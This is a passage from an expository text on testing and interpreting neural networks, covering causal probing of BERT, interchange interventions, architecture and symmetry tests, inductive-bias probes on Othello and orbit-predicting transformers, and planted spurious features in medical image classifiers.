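Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found evidence that BERT encodes syntactic information redundantly. They split each word's representation in half and estimated how much information each half carried about the word's depth in the parse tree. The halves carried about 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), but the whole carried only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

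When a representation contains several copies of the same syntactic information, a dropout probe is forced to learn all of them because a random part of its input is blanked out in each training batch. Researchers then used the probe to adjust a representation towards a different parse. In one test, a version of BERT trained to answer questions read "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and had to say who had the telescope. Earlier work had found no sign that this model used syntax. With dropout probes, changing the parse shifted its answers in all three sets of test sentences, although the effect was weaker for some constructions than for others.

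Interventions using the same probes changed predicted probabilities by no more than one percentage point in two versions of BERT trained for natural language inference, even when the training data included HANS, which penalises reliance on shared words. This fits the earlier evidence that such models rely on word overlap, but the main test was poor at detecting syntax because both models answered "entailment" to every prompt, with or without the intervention.

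### Damage to other properties

Erasing a property can change a network's output even when the network doesn't use that property, because erasure can remove other information too. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT back the true labels they had erased and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, to 97.3%, but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so erasing grammatical roles must have removed other information.

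*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a trade-off in which a more powerful intervention may change the target property more thoroughly but also damage other properties more. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues measured both effects in BERT. In a sentence such as "The boy with the keys locks the door", they hid the verb and tried to change the encoded grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing that of the nearer noun, "keys". They then used separately trained probes to check the altered representations.

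Completeness measures how fully the target property changed, and selectivity how well the other property survived. (This is a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method that changes everything, or nothing, gets a low score:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in BERT's last layer. INLP is the erasure procedure from amnesic probing.

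| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | reverses the property, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | reverses it, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | reverses it, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | reverses it, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erases it, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases it, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

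AlterRep uses the same trained classifiers as INLP, but it pushes the representation from singular to plural, or the reverse, instead of deleting the distinction. With most settings, it cut BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb from 98.6% to almost zero, which is strong evidence that BERT uses the subject's number. But in layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods were more reliable than AlterRep, and no method was reliable in every layer.

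Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because an erased representation corresponds to no possible sentence. An English noun can change from singular to plural, as "boy" does to "boys", but it cannot lack number. The score may also be a little unfair to erasure, since the probes used for checking were not trained on erased representations and may misclassify them. The study covers one old model and two properties with two values each, so its figures are more useful for comparing kinds of method than for predicting how any of them would perform on a current system.

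### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

A swap can change the output in the expected way through a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, illustrates this with a toy network that has three hidden numbers. For an input x, these are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The input affects the output only through h₃, because h₁ does not enter the output and h₂ is always 0.

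For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). If a researcher swaps only the component along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, the difference is (2, 2, 0). The base state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's output. She would think she had found where the network stores x, but the swap used the variation in h₁ to activate h₂ and left h₃ unchanged.

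The paper proposes removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, here h₁, and repeating the swap. Base and source are identical along h₂, so the second swap changes nothing, which shows that the first result was an illusion. Researchers disagree about how often such illusions occur in real networks. In a published reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues dispute Makelov's interpretation of one case.

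In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine another warning sign: swapping a learned part of a representation often changes the output more than swapping all of it. In a sentiment study they discuss, one direction found by DAS scored 109.8% on a scale where replacing the whole state scores 100%. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole. So if the whole state moves the output by 10 units and a learned direction moves it by 30, the rest must move it back by 20.

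Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to how DAS learns. Its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger changes in the output, so it favours directions that overshoot the effect of the whole state. On film reviews, directions learned this way in the state just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the whole state's effect across six small language models. When they trained DAS to match the whole state's effect instead, the effect of the learned directions came close to it across fourteen models.

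Researchers who report a learned swap should therefore also report the whole-state swap. In the toy network, though, this comparison would not reveal that the learned swap is misleading, because both swaps change the output by 4.

### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation because many researchers believe that networks encode features along straight directions. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between network and algorithm can be any reversible function. They prove that a perfect match then always exists, under five conditions:

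- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct. (Network B breaks this condition, since its hidden layer merges colour with ink.)
- In every layer, some setting of the numbers produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The match covers every algorithm that solves the same task, and every swap whose values come from actual inputs or from earlier swaps of the same kind. This is possible because each hidden state identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table and send each swap to a state that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

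Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". Only the two larger of the four Pythia models they tested had learned to do this. Yet with a nonlinear map, a simple algorithm for the task reached 100% interchange accuracy on all four models when their weights were still random, so a perfect score can come entirely from the map.

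Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough to explain a network without an assumption about how it encodes information. They advise using a linear map where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise balancing the map's complexity against its accuracy, though they admit they have no principled way to choose that balance. Results with linear maps tracked the largest Pythia model's progress during training more closely than results with nonlinear maps, but even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself.

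How much this matters in practice depends on whether networks use nonlinear encodings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that do, but reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model realises a causal variable this way. Nonlinear interventions are more reliable in BERT's earlier layers, which is a reason not to rule this out.

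Two checks from the same experiments offer some protection. The first fits the map to an untrained copy of the network, where a high score means that the result comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. The second tests the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low.

### Difference-makers for the network and for the disease

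In the study of subject-verb agreement, a swap that changed the verb was easy to evaluate because English grammar determines which noun the verb should agree with. Medicine seldom has such a rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state that this kind of research aims to explain the networks themselves and that applications such as diagnosis are secondary. They call an explanation faithful if its steps match the network's internal steps. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can describe a network that gives the wrong diagnosis.

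Suppose well-controlled swaps show that a classifier's diagnoses depend on a faint texture around the mole that no dermatologist has described. The texture could be an early effect of melanoma, or a trace of image compression from the camera at a clinic that sees the worst cases. The swaps would give the same result either way. To find out which, researchers would need biopsies and photographs of the same moles from other cameras.

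## Tests of what the architecture assumes

Sullivan's example of a structural idealization, that a fully connected network treats its inputs as causally independent, needs correcting, because such a network can learn that one input matters only in combination with another. Suppose a disease is likely when a patient has exactly one of two signs, a and b, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. No model that merely adds a contribution from each sign can express this rule. A fully connected network with two hidden numbers can:

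h₁ = max(0, a + b)
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

With one sign the output is 1 − 0 = 1, and with both it is 2 − 2 = 0. The formula doesn't represent whether a influences b, but it doesn't rule that out either. If one sign causes the other, the network can still learn what each combination indicates.

A fully connected network has a different sort of bias, since its design favours no arrangement of the inputs. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three, over the picture. It therefore combines neighbouring pixels first and treats every part of the picture alike. This suits photographs, in which neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and the object may be anywhere. A fully connected network has to learn both facts from examples.

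### Shuffling the pixels

To see the difference, the tester picks one random reordering of the pixels, applies it to every training and test image, and retrains the network from scratch. Ivan (2019) did this in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* with a convolutional network and a fully connected one, using handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10).

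| Images | Convolutional, natural | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, natural | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Clothing | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Colour photographs | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On the photographs, shuffling lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 31.6 points but did not lower the fully connected network's. The convolutional network was also less accurate than the fully connected one on shuffled images in every row of the table, so its reliance on neighbouring pixels had become a disadvantage. When Ivan replaced its layers with two that combined widely spaced pixels, accuracy on the shuffled photographs rose to 62%. This fits his explanation that shuffling turns short-range patterns into long-range ones.

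*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) explains why shuffling the pixels doesn't harm the fully connected network. Each number in the first hidden layer depends on a weighted sum of all the pixels, so reordering the pixels has the same effect as reordering the weights. The starting weights are all drawn at random from the same distribution, so every ordering is equally likely. Training then adjusts each weight according to its own pixel, wherever that pixel sits. The final predictions are therefore the same, apart from differences caused by the random starting weights. This randomness may explain why Ivan's fully connected network lost 6.9 points on birds and gained 4 on frogs while its overall accuracy barely changed.

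This neutrality increases the amount of training data needed. In one of the paper's examples, an input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is that number's sign. For common training methods, a fully connected network's output for a new input depends only on the inner products of that input with the training inputs. If no training input had its nonzero number in the same position, these products are all zero and the output is no better than a guess. After d/2 training examples, this is still the case for at least half of the positions. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns at one applies to the rest.

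Li and colleagues also point out that a wide enough fully connected network can reproduce any convolutional network exactly if some weights are set to zero and others are made equal. The two designs differ more in what they learn during training than in what they can express. A tester who studies only the architecture will miss this difference, so an architecture test usually has to involve training.

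A fully connected network makes no assumption about which pixels are related, which is wasteful for photographs of moles but not false. A convolutional network assumes that neighbouring inputs are related, and this would be false of a list of blood tests in alphabetical order, where adjacent entries have nothing in common. The false assumption would be a structural idealization, and reordering the list before training would be an easy way to look for it.

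### Symmetry tests

A symmetry of a phenomenon is a change that leaves it as it was. Turning the camera does not alter a mole, so for any rotation g and photograph x, a classifier f should satisfy

f(g(x)) = f(x)

Suppose a classifier gives a mole a 62% probability of melanoma, but 38% when the same photograph is upside down. A tester can conclude that the classifier is treating orientation as a difference-maker without knowing whether the mole is malignant. Some other outputs should change in step with the input. For example, if someone rotates a whole solar system, the force on each planet keeps its strength and turns with the system.

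This kind of failure may come from the network's design or from training photographs that all had the same orientation. A tester can find out which by repeating the check on copies of the network with random weights. If the outputs still match, the architecture enforces the symmetry. If only the trained network passes, it learned the symmetry from examples and may lose it on unfamiliar images.

A design can also enforce a symmetry that the target lacks, so passing a symmetry test is good only when the target has the symmetry too. A network that must give an X-ray and its mirror image the same output cannot detect that a patient's heart is on the wrong side. Ivan's shuffle is a symmetry test for a whole learning procedure, and nobody would want a skin classifier to pass it if that meant accuracy as low as the fully connected network's.

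### Restricting the architecture

Another way to test what a design contributes is to remove something from it and train it on the same data. BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, are image networks that score small patches of a photograph separately and add up the scores, so the arrangement of the patches cannot affect the total. With patches 33 pixels wide, a BagNet still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs.

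As with language models trained on hypotheses alone, the result shows only that the task can be solved on these data without using overall shape. A BagNet trained to classify moles would contain a clear structural idealization. Dermatologists compare one half of a mole with the other, but a BagNet adds up scores for small patches, so it cannot detect a mismatch between distant parts.

Ordinary convolutional networks rely on local detail. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet about 22%. When the researchers trained the same architecture on images repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the label, it chose shape about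 81% of the time. The network's small sliding grids, which cover only a few pixels at a time, therefore don't explain the preference for texture on their own.

In a 2020 follow-up, Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith found that the choice of architecture had a small effect on texture bias, while the way developers cropped, blurred and recoloured the training images had a much larger one. The bias that had looked structural came mostly from the data. To attribute a fault to an architecture, a tester therefore needs to vary the architecture and the training data separately.

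### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test of whether a network has picked up the full structure of its target, based on how the model learns new tasks. (A foundation model is one that developers train on a large body of data and then adapt to many uses.) Symmetry tests and restricted designs do not reveal this. The tester first writes down a world model, a rule φ that assigns each input x to a state of the target. In a board game, x might be the list of moves so far and φ(x) the resulting board.

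She then invents many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each, and compares the copies' predictions on other inputs. The labels are arbitrary, so there is no right answer for a state that a dataset leaves out. What matters is whether inputs in the same state get the same prediction. If m_D is the model after fine-tuning on dataset D, the two scores are, before scaling:

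respecting state = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )
distinguishing state = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

One of the paper's test cases is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and steps right (R), steps left (L) or waits (W). Here are invented predictions from four fine-tuned copies of a model:

| Copy | RRL (ends at 2) | RWW (ends at 2) | RRR (ends at 4) |
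|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two walks end in the same place, and three of the four copies give them the same label, so the score for respecting state is 0.75. Comparing each of them with the third walk gives eight comparisons, of which three agree, so the score for distinguishing state is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. A model that always answered 0 would get a perfect score for respecting state and zero for distinguishing it, which is why the test needs both. Since two different states will often share a random label by luck, Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 uninformative. (An appendix gives the scale the other way round, but the results make sense only with 1 as the good end.)

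### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap, so the same moves in a different order can leave different colours on the board. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move from lists of moves in 20 million games, and over 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal. The researchers then ran the probe with 100 datasets of 100 examples, using openings that were all reorderings of the same moves, so that a network could not do well just by noticing which squares were full.

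For comparison, they fine-tuned untrained copies with random starting weights. The last two columns come from a separate, more ordinary task, in which the networks learned to identify which player had more discs.

| Network | Respecting, untrained | Respecting, trained | Distinguishing, untrained | Distinguishing, trained | Disc majority, untrained | Disc majority, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
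| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

The untrained transformer, which had not been trained on any Othello games, matched the trained one at respecting state and clearly beat it at distinguishing state. This makes it hard to accept without qualification Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the trained networks make poor use of the board when they learn something new. If the scores measured how well a network captures the board, they would imply that training made the transformer worse, yet training raised its accuracy on the disc-majority task by 20 points.

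The paper reports that networks with better scores also adapt better to such tasks, citing correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 with a combined score, respecting / (1 − distinguishing). It prints these correlations without their signs. Recalculating the ones for prediction error from the ten published rows gives almost the same sizes, but a higher combined score went with a larger error on all three tasks tested, which contradicts the claim. The untrained RNN contributes heavily to this result because its answers to different inputs were almost unrelated, which gave it a score of 0.990 for distinguishing state. The Othello scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a network has learned the board.

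Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and training a network only to predict moves does little to make it distinguish such boards. The trained transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.458 on pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 on other pairs, and all five networks scored lower on the pairs with the same legal moves. The networks seem to have kept the information that mattered for predicting moves and blurred some of the rest, although the rest affects who wins.

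### Orbits without Newton's law

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999).

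A planet moves little between observations, so even predicting that it stays put works well one step ahead. A hundred steps ahead, the transformer's squared error was about a thousandth of the error from that prediction.

The state of a Newtonian system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state and fine-tuned the transformer on each. Because the outputs were now continuous, the researchers used the average squared difference to measure how similar the predictions for two inputs were. They compared the result with that of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

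They also tested a quantity that physicists care about. Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G a constant. After fine-tuning the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, the researchers ran it on others and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. They did this for five samples of solar systems.

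| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the laws the search found resembles Newton's law, and three leave out distance. When the oracle made the predictions, the same search found the correct law all five times.

The experiment is good evidence that the fine-tuned transformer had not learned Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that it contained five other laws. Vafa and colleagues infer that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, yet all five formulas describe the predictions of a single network. If those predictions are simply inaccurate, many odd formulas will fit them about equally badly, and the search may settle on a different one each time. The oracle's success shows that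 the search works on good predictions, but not how it behaves on noisy ones.

The researchers repeated the training with pairs of bodies of similar mass to test whether the unequal masses in the solar systems had caused the false law. They again got a false law, m₁/eʳ, and did not establish which part of the design or training was responsible.

### Tracing the failure to the design

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the architecture and input format. They found three problems, the first of which is a clear structural idealization. Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens by cutting each axis into 7,000 bins. The axes run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so each bin is about 2 million kilometres wide. The transformer represents each bin by its own list of 768 numbers, which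 start out random. Before training, the representations of two neighbouring bins are therefore as unrelated as those of two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so they do not reflect distances in space.

Training might have repaired this, so Liu and colleagues took the published network and fitted a linear probe to predict a bin's position from its list of numbers. The R² was only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit as the probe recovered it, the circle had broken up into four fuzzy clouds. In small experiments with waves in one dimension, they measured how the error of such a map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

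1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and offsetting that increase takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes the positions less precise.

An alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates themselves, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to instability. When the network predicts many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this growth by forcing each prediction onto a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every training set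 size. Without noise, they could work worse than bins when the training set was large, which agrees with the earlier result.

Even then the network did not settle on a solution based on forces. The third problem was its context length, the number of past positions it receives. Under Newton's laws, two are enough. If p(t) is the planet's position at step t and Δ the time between steps, then approximately

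p(t+1) = 2p(t) − p(t−1) + Δ² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and Δ = 0.2. Its last position was (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct next point on the circle.

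A network that receives a hundred positions can also fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Kepler described the orbits this way decades before Newton explained them. Liu and colleagues trained networks with both context lengths, used linear probes to test which quantities the networks encoded, and reported the best result from any layer.

| Context length | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
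|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| 100 positions | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

At intermediate context lengths, the encoding shifted steadily from one kind of quantity to the other. The longer context also gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the context length by accuracy alone would therefore have gotten a model that used Kepler's solution.

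Unlike the bins, a long context does not make the network assume anything false, and an ellipse describes these orbits correctly. But the ellipse does not help answer what force acts on the planet, or what would happen if a second star came near. Limiting the context to two positions builds in a true assumption about Newtonian motion, that the past matters only through the present position and velocity. The same limit would be a structural idealization in a model of a disease whose course depends on what happened years before.

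The repair is more convincing for the bins than for the forces. Giving the network coordinates removes the false assumption by construction, and the gain in accuracy confirms that the assumption had mattered. The evidence that the two-position network computes forces comes only from probes, which cannot show that the network uses what they read. The probes' success is also partly a matter of arithmetic, because the equation above can be rearranged to give the force. If a probe can read the last two positions and an accurate next one from a layer, the horizontal and vertical parts of the force can be read from that layer too. The sun's mass was also the same in every simulation, so these networks never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their repaired network, so nobody knows whether the network would now extrapolate as Newton's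 law requires.

### Damage from fine-tuning

In a second paper from 2026, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues dispute the original finding on different grounds. They argue that the orbit transformer had encoded a good deal about force and that fine-tuning destroyed that information. They trained a replica of the network, then compared methods of extracting the force from it on 50 test sets with conditions outside its training range.

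| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The probe on the frozen network worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers. This counts against Liu and colleagues' view that a poor map of space in the first layer rules out a better one in later layers. Full fine-tuning changed the later layers a great deal. Speed and distance became harder to read from them, but mass did not.

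Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data. Every star in the fine-tuning set they reconstructed had the same mass, whereas the original training had covered a wide range. This explanation fits the part of Vafa and colleagues' study that used our solar system, which has only one star. It fits the five false laws less well, because Vafa and colleagues report that the 9,000 systems behind those laws had stars of between half and five times the Sun's mass.

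Symbolic regression on the output of the frozen network's probe did not recover Newton's law either. It found a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on distance and mass, whereas the true law multiplies the masses together. An average error of 24.5% is also large for a quantity that follows exactly from the state. The two papers' measurements can both be correct, because the network may encode force roughly without using that encoding on a new task, much as BERT's last layer encoded phrase boundaries that it did not use.

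Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulated supernovae. The networks predicted the simulations badly, and a linear probe detected almost no trace of the gas's internal energy in them. Fine-tuning a whole network on that quantity raised the correlation to 0.71. A tester who saw only this figure might credit the original training with something the network had learned during the test.

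The original study shows signs of the same sensitivity. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples for the Othello transformer from 10 to 500, its score for respecting state fell from 0.862 to 0.578 and its score for distinguishing state rose from 0.363 to 0.853. Changing the number of training steps had much less effect. Testers should therefore report these scores over a range of settings, alongside the scores of an untrained copy and a probe on the frozen network.

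### Targets without a known structure

Planetary orbits and board games suit these tests because their rules are already known. Vafa and colleagues had to specify the state of the system before they could test for it, which they list as a limitation. A poor score means that the network does not follow that description, but it does not show what the network follows instead. Liu and colleagues tried a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. If the law had been unknown, they would not have had this reason to try two, and prediction accuracy would have favored a longer context.

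The full probe also requires access to the model's weights and enough computing power to fine-tune a hundred copies, so Vafa and colleagues could not run it on commercial language models. They instead gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all current in mid-2025, a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times. They asked the models to predict the force at the remaining times without telling them what the numbers represented. Most of the predictions were poor, but the models were not fine-tuned, so the test provides little evidence about how they would learn from fine-tuning.

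Nobody has a complete list of the states a mole can be in, but a tester could try part of the method on a skin classifier by using features that dermatologists can grade. She could grade photographs by border and colour, invent labels that depend only on those grades, and fine-tune copies of the classifier on photographs without ink. She would then test the copies on pairs of photographs that differ only in whether ink is present, because differences in size or texture could also change the labels. If the copies consistently gave the two photographs in a pair different labels, the classifier's reliance on ink would have carried over to tasks where ink had never predicted anything.

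## Experiments with planted features that check the tests themselves

Any of the tests described so far can give a wrong result, and for an ordinary trained network nobody knows the right answer to check it against. Researchers therefore plant a feature that correlates with one label in the training data, train a model, confirm that the model relies on the feature, and then see whether a detection method finds it. They also need a model trained without the planted correlation to check for false positives, because a method that reported the feature in every model would never miss a case. Waterbirds also contains a planted correlation, but its designers used it to compare training methods.

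### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this design to test methods that explain image classifiers. Their classifiers estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis in X-rays of knees, or recognised ten breeds of dog. In one class of images, they planted a hospital's tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they might put the tag "MGH" on every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty.

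To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they took untagged images that it had not labelled "pre-puberty", added the tag and counted how many it now gave that label:

spurious score = P(answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag, given that it was not without the tag)

A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every planted feature and every class. They tested three kinds of explanation:

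- Feature attribution scores each pixel for its influence on the output and shows the scores as a heatmap. The simplest version, the gradient, measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
- Concept activation (TCAV) trains a linear probe for a concept the user names, then measures how the output for a class responds when the representation moves in the probe's direction.
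- Training point ranking estimates which training examples most affected the model's error on a given input.

The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. A good method should score high for the spurious model and low for the normal one.

| Method | Bone age, spurious | Bone age, normal | Knee, spurious | Knee, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
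|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag, but almost as strongly for models that did not rely on it. With the gradient method on dogs, the normal model's map was closer to the ideal than the spurious model's. Some of these apparent false alarms may partly reflect real reliance on the tag, because the spurious score counts only changed answers and misses smaller shifts in probability, like those of the hypothetical mole classifier described earlier.

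None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user named them, but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. If the user tested only the finger joints, wrist and other parts that radiologists examine, its scores for the spurious and normal models did not differ detectably. Training point ranking had a similar limitation. Given a tagged X-ray, it listed more tagged training images for the spurious model, but a user would have to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice the tags.

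A user who does not suspect the tag might look only at heatmaps of untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the user would not detect the problem from these heatmaps, but their similarity scores are hard to interpret. For three of the four methods on bone age, the spurious and normal models' maps had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ. But maps from two normal networks trained from different random weights might differ just as much, and a user with only one network would have no second map for comparison.

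### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious features. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
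|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The median rating fell below the middle of the scale only when people had both a warning and TCAV. The paper concludes that no method was effective without a warning. That is a little harsh, because unwarned participants who saw heatmaps or TCAV rated the spurious model a point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated both 4. The explanations seem to have made people less confident in the model without giving them enough reason to reject it.

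Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that existing ways of evaluating explanations have serious weaknesses, and that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all. They called for new techniques that make better use of the information in explanations. Both papers could be right, since an explanation may contain traces of a hidden cue that a person would miss.

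### Planted correlations in real scans

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, planted correlations between labels and features that real scans already had, rather than an artificial feature such as a pasted tag. They started with breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients and trained networks to detect whether an image slice contains a tumour. For one version of the training data, they took all the tumour slices from Caucasian patients and all the tumour-free slices from Asian patients. Other versions used menopausal status, the planned type of surgery or the strength of the scanner's magnet. In another, they turned the images of one class upside down. The validation images, used to choose the best network, had the same correlation as the training images, but the test images came from randomly chosen patients.

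| Feature tied to the label | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | Vision Transformer, validation | Vision Transformer, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (400 patients) | 75% | 77% | 76% | 81% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% | 81% | 71% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| Magnet strength | 99% | 52% | 99% | 55% |
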